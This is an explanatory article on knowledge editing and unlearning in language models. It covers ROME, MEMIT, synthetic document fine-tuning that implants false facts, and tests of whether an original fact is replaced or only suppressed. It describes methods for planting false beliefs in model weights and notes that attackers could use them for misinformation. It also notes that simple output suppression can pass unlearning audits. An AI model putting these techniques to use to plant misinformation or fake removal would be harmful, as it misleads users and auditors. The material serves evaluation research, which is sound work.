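# How to Tell Whether an Overwritten Fact in a Language Model Has Been Replaced or Only Suppressed

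## How a language model stores a fact and how the fact is overwritten

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. During *pretraining*, the longest stage of building the model, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text and keep adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers don't enter facts into the network. It learns them because they improve its predictions. For example, it predicts the next token after "The Space Needle is located in the city of" better if it gives "Seattle" a high probability, and after pretraining a good model does this reliably.

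Some of what a model learns this way is wrong, and some of it goes out of date. Pretraining a new model to fix one fact would be far too expensive, so researchers have developed ways to change single facts in a trained model. This field is called *knowledge editing* or *model editing*. Safety researchers also want to control what a model treats as true, and an attacker could use the same techniques to plant misinformation.

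The usual oven temperature for a cake is 350°F, and a pretrained model will give that figure. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model to give 450°F instead. The World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948, and someone could train a model to answer 1949. The *original answer* is what the model gave after pretraining, before anyone changed it (350°F, 1948), and the *new answer* is what someone edited or trained it to give instead (450°F, 1949). Two differences between these cases matter for testing. An oven temperature is connected to browning, baking times and the wear on ovens, while little follows from the WHO's founding year except the dates of its anniversaries. The new answers also differ in plausibility, since 450°F would burn most cakes, while 1949 looks as likely as 1948 to anyone who doesn't know the year.

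### Weights, activations and layers

A model contains two kinds of numbers. *Weights* stay fixed once training stops and are the same for every input. The network uses them to compute *activations* for each input, and these disappear when the run ends. So anything a model retains about cakes from one question to the next must be in the weights, even though researchers often look for it in the activations.

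Present-day language models are mostly *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and passes this through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l* as a running sum:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The term *a* comes from *attention*, which carries information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. The term *m* comes from a *feed-forward* block, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token's state at a time. It multiplies the state by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the network computes the next-token probabilities from the final token's hidden state. Because every layer adds to the sum, an early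 layer's contribution stays in it, though later layers may amplify or outweigh it.

### Where a fact sits

Research on model editing represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (World Health Organization, founding year, 1948) or (cake baking, optimal temperature, 350°F). The prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object.

To find where this happens, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. They first ran it normally and recorded every activation. Then they added random noise to the tokens of the subject, such as "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the first run, to measure how much of the lost probability that state recovered.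 In the middle of the network, the largest recovery was 8.7 points, from the state at layer 15 over the last token of the subject. Restoring only the MLP contributions recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

From this they proposed that the MLPs in the middle layers work as a memory, taking in an encoding of the subject and producing an encoding of its known properties. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies that output to the end of the prompt, where the answer appears. The evidence consists of averages, and even the best of these states restores less than half of what the noise took away, so much of the fact could be stored elsewhere. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning*, a 2025 paper, hypothesizes that pretrained knowledge is spread over several layers and only edited knowledge is stored in one.

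### Locate-and-edit

Locate-and-edit methods take the memory picture literally. They pick a layer and change its second MLP matrix by direct calculation. The best-known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper. ROME treats the matrix, W, as a lookup table. Multiplying W by a *key*, a vector that stands for a subject, gives a *value*, a vector that stands for what the model has stored about that subject.

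To change the founding year of the WHO, an editor would run the model over the organisation's name in 50 short random contexts and average the activations inside the MLP at the last token of the name. This average is the key, k. The editor then searches for a value, v, that makes the model complete "The World Health Organization dates from" with 1949 when the MLP puts it out at that point, while leaving the continuation of "World Health Organization is a" almost as it was. The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

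W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text and is included to keep the change from disturbing other stored associations. Since uᵀk is 1, multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the layer now returns the new value. For any other key q, the result is Wq + (v − Wk)(uᵀq), which is the old output plus a share of the change. If uᵀq is 0.6, the output shifts by 60 percent of the change, and if uᵀq is zero, the output stays the same. The edit is called rank-one because the added matrix is the product of a single column and a single row.

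The formula suggests why the original answer might survive. The old matrix W is still a term in the sum, and subtracting Wk cancels the layer's old output only for inputs whose key resembles k, and only in this layer. The edit doesn't change what other layers contribute towards 1948, or any route to the fact that starts from a different subject, such as a question about which UN agency dates from 1948. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which extended the approach to thousands of edits at once under the name MEMIT, acknowledges that each direction of a fact needs its own edit, as with "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". A later descendant, AlphaEdit, confines the update to directions that have almost no effect on a large body of reference facts, which protects other facts better but does nothing further about the original answer.

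W cannot be read directly from the edited matrix, which contains only the sum of W and the update. But Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used the edited weights, with no information about the edit, to recover the original output for about 94 percent of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and at best 63 percent in the newer Qwen2.5.

### Fine-tuning on contradicting statements

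A more obvious way to overwrite a fact is *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a finished model on more text, adjusting the weights by the same procedure as before. Counterfactual fine-tuning uses text that contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, such as sentences that put the founding of the WHO in 1949. Training continues until the model gives "1949" a high enough probability. The developers don't need to know where the fact is stored, because the training procedure determines which weights change and by how much.

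Fine-tuning is enough to make a model give the new answer after a single edit. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL as a baseline and reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the edited statements, compared with 99.8 percent for ROME. But the training text covers only the edited sentence, so a model can fit it by learning to put "1949" after a certain string of words, without changing anything else it has stored about the WHO.

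### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is a response to that weakness. It fine-tunes the model on text that resembles what it would have seen in pretraining if the new answer had been true. Slocum and colleagues start by writing a *universe context*, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which cakes are baked at 450°F, with supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then proposes types of document (academic papers, news articles, textbooks), comes up with ideas for particular documents of each type, writes them in full, and finally criticises and revises them. In a chat-format variant for the cake fact, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for a reading list, and the answer presents 450°F as an established standard that gives a dark crust and an even rise.

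For each fact, the researchers generated 40,000 documents of around 500 tokens each, about 20 million tokens in total, for roughly $80. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, excluding the tag itself from the training objective. Without these two precautions, the model kept bringing up the implanted fact in unrelated contexts. For example, a model trained on a false story about the ALS drug Relyvrio might mention the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. According to the researchers, the tag lets the model learn the content while tying its tendency to write about it to a cue that users never type.

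SDF trains the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. The result, as with ROME, is the old weights plus an update. SDF's update is learned from a large and varied body of text and has rank 64 in the main runs, while ROME's has rank one. Experiments are needed to determine whether these differences are enough to displace the original answer.

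### The 24 facts of Slocum and colleagues

Most of the detailed evidence on this question comes from one set of experiments by Slocum and colleagues. They implanted 24 false facts, generally one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model with about 70 billion weights that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. For a few tests they used other models. They tested the effect of longer deliberation on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B for an experiment that needed 20 false and 20 true facts in the same network. They sorted the 24 facts into four classes by how plausible each would seem to the model before it was implanted.

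| Class | Facts | Example | Relation to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days and the tariffs never took effect | No training text contradicts it |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022 | Contradicts reported events, though not basic knowledge |
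| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible; contradicts technical knowledge on inspection |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

The classes are rules of thumb, but a measurable quantity underlies them. The probability that the unedited model gives to the false option in a multiple-choice question predicts how well SDF will implant the fact, with an r² near 0.6 on most of the tests. The model never learned an answer that contradicts the five facts from after its cutoff, so it has no original answer to replace or suppress. Success with these facts shows that SDF can add knowledge but leaves open whether it can displace any.

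The cake fact belongs to the egregious class. Besides the false baking temperature, the implanted story recommends frozen butter, a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and olive oil, vinegar and boiling water in the batter. A score for "the cake fact" therefore covers all of this bad baking advice, some of which is stranger than the temperature. The WHO date would be hard to classify. It contradicts well-documented history, which sounds egregious, but a one-year error is far less extreme than an inverse cube law.

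The researchers compared SDF with two other methods. The first, AlphaEdit, cannot take in a narrative, so they split each universe context into single-sentence claims and edited those in. The second was prompting. A language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) for each false fact, and the researchers kept the most effective. Prompting does not change the weights, so a prompted model still holds the original answer and is useful as a known case of suppression. In most of the behavioural tests, another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses. Overall, AlphaEdit did badly, and SDF did well except on the egregious facts.

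### What the standard scores leave open

Most editing papers use a smaller set of measures. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *CoME*, define the usual three. *Efficacy* is success on the edited prompt itself: the model completes "The World Health Organization dates from" with 1949. *Generality* is success when the wording changes. *Locality* is the absence of damage elsewhere, so that UNICEF, for example, still dates from 1946. They made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and obtained these success rates in percent:

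| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 29.0 | 28.1 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME was designed for single edits and performs very poorly at this scale. MEMIT appears to do best by a clear margin, but none of the three columns measures what happened to the original answer. A model that answers 1949 under every rewording and leaves its answers about UNICEF unchanged would get full marks whether or not 1948 was still in the weights. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a forum post replicating some of the SDF work, calls the metrics the core problem of the whole enterprise.

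Evidence suggests that the original answer often survives an edit. Jung and colleagues argue that old and new knowledge coexist afterward, and they subtract a vector for the old answer while inserting the new one. This raised MEMIT's generality on GPT-J from 88.6 to 91.1. The modest gain is consistent with their account but doesn't test it, because they report no attempt to recover the old answers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) proposes that when ROME or MEMIT changes radium to krypton, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal into the running sum, later attention layers focus on that signal, and the model fails to retrieve radium even though the knowledge is still there. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) tried to recover the old answers by training a signal that is fed in with the prompt, without changing the edited weights. Across three models and five editing techniques,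 this recovered the original answer for 80.07 percent of edited facts that were not used to train the signal. Because those facts were held out of training, the signal itself is very unlikely to have supplied the answers.

An edit can also disappear without the original answer returning. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found such cases by manually examining edits after further fine-tuning. In one, the edit had changed the answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", but after the extra training the model answered "London". Anyone who checked only whether the new answer had disappeared would have recorded this as the old fact returning.

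## Defining replacement and choosing what to compare the model with

Someone who reports that a model's founding year for the WHO has changed from 1948 to 1949 could be making any of four claims. A later claim in the table can be true even if an earlier one is false, and each needs a different comparison to support it.

| Claim | What it means for the WHO | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
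| Changed answer | Asked in the ordinary way, the model answers 1949 | Answers before and after the edit |
| Integration | The model uses 1949 as it uses facts from pretraining, for example by putting the fiftieth anniversary in 1999 | The new answer with facts the model learned in pretraining |
| No advantage | Pressure, intervention or further training brings back 1948 no more easily than 1947 or 1950 | The original answer with equally plausible false answers |
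| Erasure | Nobody could work out from the weights that the original answer was 1948 | The edited weights with those that a different original answer would have led to |

If the answer has changed but 1948 keeps an advantage, the original answer is *suppressed*. If the new answer is integrated and 1948 has no advantage, the new answer has *replaced* the original.

The usual efficacy and generality scores measure only whether the model gives the new answer. Slocum and colleagues split integration into three testable properties. The model should use the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly, maintain it under scrutiny and direct challenge, and represent it internally much as it represents true statements.

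Integration doesn't guarantee that the original answer has lost its advantage. A model might use 450°F in every recipe it writes and still go back to 350°F after a little further training. Conversely, a clumsy edit might destroy whatever the model had stored about 1948 and leave it able to produce 1949 only after one familiar phrase, which is neither suppression nor replacement.

A model can also have an advantage that its answers don't show. The experiment in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) wrote facts into a model one after another. After twenty writes, the model got some earlier facts wrong, but those facts were still detectable in its log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to possible answers).

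If the fact has been erased, there is no advantage, because no procedure can extract from the weights what they don't contain. But finding no advantage doesn't prove erasure, because testers try only some procedures. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attempts to make trained models forget something (*unlearning*), similarly argues that passing a test supports removal only for the paths, conditions and times that the test covered.

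Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), uses three levels instead of four claims. At the lowest level, the model suppresses the knowledge in its outputs under standard prompting. At the middle level, the knowledge is weakened but not entirely gone. At the highest, it is absent from both outputs and internal representations. The levels describe only how much of the old knowledge remains, not how well a new answer works. Even the highest is weaker than erasure, because a fact can remain in the weights without appearing in the activations a tester reads.

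### Facts that changed in the world

Some edits should not erase the old fact. *History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes correcting an error from updating a fact that used to be true. For example, a model that learns of a new US president should still be able to name the previous one. The paper writes each fact with the dates between which it holds, so an update ends the old value's period and starts one for the new value.

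One test used 8,820 chains of dated facts, each starting from a value that GPT-J could already recall. After one ROME edit per fact, the model correctly answered 99.99 percent of questions about the current value, but only 2.41 percent of questions that asked for the old value by its dates. The scores for MEMIT were 99.66 and 2.22 percent. The ROME results fit how the method works, because the key it edits represents the subject, which is the same whether a question concerns 2016 or 2020.

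Yin and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting, but their questions only measured what the model answers by default. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* found, on a different set of facts, that most original answers can still be recovered from GPT-J after MEMIT edits. So an edited model can fail to give the old value when a user asks about the past, yet still store that value in its weights when the editor wanted it removed.

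Yin and colleagues propose editing the historical and current values together, each with its dates. *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024) instead stores dated edits in a graph outside the model, which the model uses when it answers.

A tester therefore has to decide what kind of change the edit represents before counting every appearance of the original answer as a failure. A founding year doesn't change, so a model that has really replaced 1948 should no longer give it. But if the implanted story is that bakers gave up 350°F some years ago, a model that calls 350°F the old standard has learned the story correctly. It would fail only if it gave 350°F as the current standard.

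### Removal as zero information

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal, using the WHO as their example. It relies on *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A, B) = H(B) − H(B | A)

H(B) is the uncertainty about B in bits, and H(B | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. Two equally likely possibilities give one bit of uncertainty, and four give two bits.

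Imagine that the WHO's founding year, Y, is a coin toss between 1948 and 1949. Whichever way it lands, developers train a model on text with that year in it, which produces weights θ, and then apply an unlearning procedure U. On Deeb and Roger's definition, U has fully removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

The weights may differ between training runs because training is random, but they must not differ in any way that depends on Y. Someone who has the weights but doesn't know how the coin landed must have only an even chance of guessing correctly. If that person could guess correctly 90 percent of the time, the weights would contain at least 0.53 of the one bit of information in Y. Failing to guess better than chance doesn't show that the weights contain no information about Y, because the person may have used a poor method.

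Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. The cake temperature is a hard case for this definition because a model could get near 350°F from muffin recipes and the temperatures at which batter sets and sugar browns, even if its training text never mentioned cakes.

Replacement needs a different condition from removal, because the editor puts a new answer, N, into the weights on purpose. The weights should carry information about N and, once N is known, nothing further about Y:

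I(U(θ, N), Y | N) = 0

This condition is meaningful only if there are more than two candidates. If the year can only be 1948 or 1949 and the editor always writes the wrong one, anyone who knows that 1949 is the edited answer can infer 1948 without looking at the weights. Suppose instead that the original is equally likely to be any year from 1946 to 1950 and that the editor picks at random from the other four. Knowing that the editor chose 1949 leaves four equally likely candidates, or two bits of uncertainty. Erasure means that studying the weights doesn't reduce this uncertainty. If it narrowed the candidates to 1947 and 1948, the weights would contain one bit of information about the original answer.

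The result also depends on which part of the model the tester examines. In *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, Xu and Strohmer (2025) minimise I(S′, Z), the mutual information between the thing to remove, Z, and whatever object the tester examines, S′. A model computes its activations and outputs from its weights, so neither can contain more information about the original answer than the weights do, though they can contain much less. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives bounds for this gap. The information in the output can be very small if the last stage of the network, which turns hidden states into words, is insensitive to it. The information in the hidden states depends on the rest of the network and stays above zero whatever the last stage does.

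Mutual information is a property of many possible training runs, so nobody can compute it from one finished model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) reached a related conclusion in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Each training step uses an average over a small batch of examples, and a different batch can produce almost the same average. They showed, for standard models and datasets, that replacing every batch containing a particular example can still account for essentially the same final weights. So a model's weights could have come from training without an example even when nobody has removed anything from the model. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of a procedure.

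To show that an editing method erases original answers, a tester should use it on many facts, draw the new answers at random, and measure how often the original answers can be recovered from the edited weights. Testing a single edited fact can show that the original answer survives, but not that it is gone.

### Reference models

Because researchers cannot determine I(U(θ), Y), most compare the changed model with one that never learned the information. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term "unlearning" should be reserved for this comparison. In their definition, a developer trains a model on a dataset D and must then remove a subset F. Exact unlearning yields a model with the same probability distribution over weights as training from scratch on D without F. Approximate unlearning allows a small distance between the two distributions.

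A common version of approximate unlearning uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any test, the probability that the unlearned model triggers it may be at most e^ε times the probability for the retrained model, plus δ, and the same must hold with the models exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, if 20 percent of retrained models trigger a test, at most about 23 percent of unlearned models may trigger it. According to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), most algorithms with a proven guarantee of this kind need a convex training objective (one shaped like a single bowl), which neural networks don't have.

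A low score on the old answer is hard to interpret without a reference. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still give partly correct answers, while a model that refuses every question scores zero and resembles the retrained model less. Of the benchmarks they review, TOFU and MUSE include a retrained model for comparison. RWKU and WMDP don't, and in their view these measure suppression. They don't count knowledge editing as unlearning, because it overwrites behaviour without removing the influence of the training data.

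Further training raises the same difficulty. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data tends to bring back forgotten content, which ideally would not happen with a retrained model. If 1948 returns after 50 training steps, that count means little unless a model that never learned 1948 has gone through the same training.

For an overwritten fact, two references are useful, and they answer different questions. To judge integration, the tester would want a model that read 1949 throughout pretraining, because that is how a genuine fact behaves. To judge whether 1948 has kept an advantage, the right comparison is a model that never read any founding year for the WHO and then went through the same edit to 1949. With p for the probability that each model gives to an answer, the tester can score the advantage of 1948 over 1947 as

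ln [p(1948) / p(1947)] in the edited model − ln [p(1948) / p(1947)] in the reference

A score near zero means the edited model favours 1948 no more than it would from general knowledge alone. The subtraction also helps in the cake example, where a reference model may well prefer 350°F to 325°F for reasons unrelated to the overwritten fact.

Developers can make a reference model by removing the fact from the training text and retraining, but this takes far too much computation for a large model and a single fact. They can instead invent facts, such as the birth years of made-up people, then train one copy of a model on them and keep another copy that never sees them. Deeb and Roger used invented birthdays as a control. Their recovery procedure reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy on a model that had never learned the birthdays, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four options.

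A model learns invented facts in a short burst of extra training, and Deeb and Roger found information learned that way easier to remove than information from pretraining. A method that works on invented birthdays could therefore still fail to remove a date learned in pretraining, such as 1948.

### Certifying without a reference

Xu and Strohmer see the dependence on a retrained model as a weakness, because an auditor has to compare against a model that is random and that nobody has. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested how well an auditor can do without one. They built references for a controlled set of cases and used them to check whether criteria that take less compute gave the right results.

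The researchers used nine small open models from five families, the largest with 1.7 billion weights, and ran each with five random seeds, giving 45 cases. In each case they continued pretraining on Wikipedia text mixed with eight invented facts, four for the model to forget later and four for it to keep. They trained the reference model on the same stream without the four facts to be forgotten. Without the facts to keep, anyone could restore the model from before the extra training and call it unlearned. The researchers then applied several unlearning methods at various settings, which produced 820 candidate models.

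*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports most of its measurements as losses in *nats*. The loss on an answer is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. When the researchers rebuilt the reference three times in one case per family, the loss on individual facts typically shifted by up to 0.93 nats, and by up to 2.92 in the noisiest family. Models that had never seen a fact could therefore assign it probabilities that differed by a factor of 2.5 or more. For this reason, the paper treats the reference as a distribution of retrained models.

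Researchers commonly compare an unlearned model with the reference on the same phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung found this misleading because candidate models that passed the check had retained much of the information they were meant to forget. The models' loss on new paraphrases of the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than on facts they had never learned, a factor of about 17 in probability.

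Fixed thresholds did no better. Yang and Yeung first required that loss on the facts to keep be at most 0.5 nats, and that a model that relearned the forgotten facts end up within 0.5 nats of where it started. Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all the requirements. The reference met them in 1 of the 45 cases, so the thresholds did not measure successful forgetting. Without the reference, the low pass rate would have suggested that no method works.

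A criterion that needs no retrained model did work. For each forgotten fact, it subtracts the loss of the base model, from before the extra training, from the candidate's loss. It does the same for 16 invented facts that no model had seen. If a rank test shows that the differences are consistently lower for the forgotten facts, the criterion rejects the candidate as still holding something of them. In a final check on known cases, it rejected the model that held the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44.

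The screen has three limits that matter for overwritten facts. First, it needs a model from before the fact was learned. For 1948 that would be an early pretraining checkpoint, which an outside tester is unlikely to have. Second, it fails for facts that the model can infer from others. On TOFU, whose facts about fictitious authors follow a recognisable style, the retrained reference had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten facts, compared with about 8 on unfamiliar ones, so the screen rejected every candidate. Third, Yang and Yeung prove, under some strong assumptions, that no criterion without a reference can be reliable when the tester can't work out the correct level of forgetting from what they observe. This probably applies to the cake temperature.

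The third limit is that simple suppression can get past the test. Yang and Yeung took the model that held all the facts and lowered the scores of the forgotten answers by a fixed amount just before output. This left the knowledge untouched, yet in 12 of the 45 cases the model passed every check that relied only on running it. They note that such a model relearns the facts instantly, so a test with further training would expose it. They describe their method as a test for models produced in good faith and don't guarantee that it works against someone trying to beat it. Their models are small and each case has only four facts to forget, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger systems.

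### Controls

A tester who can't get a reference model can still rule out some mistakes by running the same test on other things.

Running the test on the *unedited model* shows whether it can find the original answer at all. If a method for reading 1948 out of the activations fails on a model that answers 1948 when asked, its failure on the edited model is not evidence that the edit removed 1948. The unedited model also shows how a recovery method affects recall when there is no edit to undo. The learned prompt signal in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* raised recall of facts in unedited models by 53.9 percent on average, relative to ordinary prompting. Some of its success on edited models may therefore come from better recall in general. The recovered answers were still in the weights, but the recovery rate is a poor measure of how well the edit hid them.

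A *true fact implanted in the same way* separates the effects of falsehood from those of the training procedure. For the cake, the tester would run the whole synthetic-document pipeline again with documents that take 350°F for granted. Any oddity that appears in both models comes from the training procedure. Slocum and colleagues used this control in their experiment with 20 false and 20 true facts. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. When they left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training, the probe identified more of the false facts about events before the knowledge cutoff. Some of that improvement probably came from signs of artificial training unrelated to truth.

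Comparing the original answer with an *arbitrary third answer* shows whether a test recovers the original or merely disrupts the new answer. Suppose an intervention makes the edited model output the original answer, 1948, in 30 percent of attempts. If it also makes the model output 1947 in 30 percent, it has only made the new answer, 1949, less likely. In the edit that changed Paris to Philadelphia, for example, more training changed the answer to London rather than back to Paris. The comparison is fair only if the tester puts equal effort into eliciting the original and the third answer. Tuning a hundred prompts to elicit 1948 and trying only one for 1947 will make 1948 seem easier to elicit even if it isn't.

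### What the tester may know

Anyone with the original weights can restore the original answer by subtracting the edited weights from the original ones and adding the result to the edited model. This works for any edit, even a perfect one, so it isn't evidence of suppression. Training the edited model on "The WHO was founded in 1948" until it says so isn't evidence either, unless a reference model needs noticeably more training to do the same.

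The recovered answer has to come from the edited weights, not from the tester. The tester still needs the original model to establish the original answer and score the results, but the recovery procedure should not use any of that model's information about the tested fact. A steering vector made by subtracting the edited model's activations from the original model's on questions about the WHO would break this rule, because the vector itself could contain the original answer, 1948.

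A tester can fairly use information about facts other than the ones being tested. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* used the unedited model's answers to train its signal on 1,000 facts, then scored it on 1,000 different ones. This works only if the first group of facts gives no hint about the second, a condition Deeb and Roger also require in their recovery experiments. Youssef and colleagues met a stricter standard by reversing ROME edits using only the edited weights.

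A tester can fairly know the procedure too. The auditor in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* knows the learning and unlearning algorithms, the order of the data, and the starting weights. If those weights are from before the model saw the data, they don't contain what it learned from that data.

The verdict also depends on what the tester may do with the model. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without any change to the weights, and as erased otherwise. By this rule, two well-known unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, erase knowledge, although the paper accepts that a model can relearn some of it with light fine-tuning. A tester allowed to fine-tune would call the same knowledge suppressed. Both verdicts fit the facts, so a report that knowledge was erased can't be compared with others unless it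 states what the tester was allowed to do.

Deeb and Roger sort tests by the threat they represent. Direct questions measure what ordinary use might reveal by accident. Jailbreaks and steering represent attackers who don't know the missing information, and relearning represents attackers who want to make the model useful again cheaply. If a developer keeps the weights private and is only worried about users, resistance to prompting may be enough. If the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them, so only tests that allow further training are relevant.

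### How many attempts, and how close is close enough

A test in which the original answer never returns shows less than it seems to. If 1948 returns with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no returns in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. Sixty attempts without a return put the rate below about 5 percent, and it takes 300 to put it below about 1 percent. At a rate of 5 percent, someone who asked a hundred times would almost certainly see 1948 at least once.

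The attempts must also be independent. Yang and Yeung report that one of their selection rules never chose a suppression method in 45 cases, which gives an upper bound of 6.4 percent on how often it would. But the 45 cases came from only nine models, and runs of the same model tend to agree. Counting each model once raises the bound to 28.3 percent. Similarly, sixty rewordings of one question about the WHO are closer to one observation than to sixty.

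A test can also be too small to find anything. Yang and Yeung's screen compares forgotten facts with unfamiliar ones by rank. With four of each, even the most extreme result has a 1 in 70 probability of occurring by chance. Because the researchers tested up to 20 candidates per case, the correction for multiple tests required 1 in 400. So the screen couldn't have rejected any model, however much it retained. It rejected none of the 820, which would have looked like a clean pass for every method. With 16 unfamiliar facts instead of four, the most extreme result has a probability of 1 in 4,845, and the screen rejected 498 models.

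To support the no-advantage claim, the tester has to show that two rates are about the same, and a non-significant difference doesn't show this. Suppose an intervention brings back 1948 in 12 of 200 attempts and 1947 in 8 of 200. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from about −1.6 to 5.6. The data are compatible with no advantage, but also with an advantage larger than the 4 percent rate for 1947.

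An *equivalence test* starts by assuming that the difference is large enough to matter and requires the data to show otherwise. Before seeing the results, the tester fixes a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. In the usual version, two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, the 90 percent interval must lie entirely inside the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the 200 attempts above fail the test. With 2,000 attempts on each year and the same rates, the interval would be about 0.9 to 3.1 and the test would pass, even though the difference is now clearly above zero. The result therefore depends on the margin as much as on the data, and here the 5-point margin is larger than the entire 4 percent rate at which 1947 appears.

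Yang and Yeung based their margin on how much the reference models differ from each other. Two models that never learned a fact differ by up to about 0.93 nats on it, so they didn't require an unlearned model to come closer than that. Of the 322 candidates that passed their screen, only 28 percent were equivalent to the never-learned level by this standard. A weakness of this approach is that the noisiest models get the widest margin. When Yang and Yeung set a separate margin for each family, 38 candidates were certified, and 29 of those came from the family whose retrained references disagreed most. When they applied the strictest family's margin to every family, only four were certified.

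## Questioning the model under rewording, pressure and pretence

Questioning a model requires only the ability to send it text, so it is usually the first test, and often the only one available to people without access to the weights. The tester starts with plain questions, adds pressure in stages, and at each stage counts how often the model gives the new answer, the original answer or something else.

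The counts mean little unless the tester has a model in a known state for comparison. Slocum and colleagues used prompted models, which still held the original answer. If a prompted model passes a test, an edited model could also pass it while still holding the original answer.

### Direct questions, rewordings and translations

For the WHO, the tester might ask for the founding year, ask again in other words, offer 1948 and 1949 as multiple-choice options, and request a short history of the organisation. Slocum and colleagues used open questions, multiple choice and a harder format called context comparison, in which the model reads full descriptions of a world where the false fact holds and of the real world, then decides which is more likely to be true. The model therefore sees the original answer and the reasons for it before it chooses.

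Direct questions are a poor guide to how thorough the training was. In one experiment, researchers kept the corpus at 40,000 documents but varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate it. With the fewest prompts, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. More varied documents greatly improved scores on tasks that use the fact indirectly but hardly changed scores on direct questions.

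The researchers also translated their open questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The SDF models gave the new answer as often as they did in English, although every training document was in English. This suggests they had learned more than how to complete certain English sentences. But the prompted models did equally well, so the result doesn't show whether the old fact was replaced or only suppressed. Translation is probably a harder test for locate-and-edit methods such as ROME, which computes its key from the English name of the subject. The Spanish name may produce a different key that the edit barely affects.

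Scoring methods can also make an edit look better than it is. Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous responses, so their scores are percentages of the clear responses only. A model that gives the new answer 20 times in 100, gives the original 5 times and hedges the other 75 times would score 80 percent. Refusals cause a similar problem for events after the knowledge cutoff. On open questions about these events, the unedited model declined to answer about 50 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model about 20 percent, and the scores cover only the remaining responses. When the unedited model answered, it also leaned towards the false versions, because the researchers had picked surprising real events, so the edit explains little of a high score on these events.

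### Instructions to doubt the training

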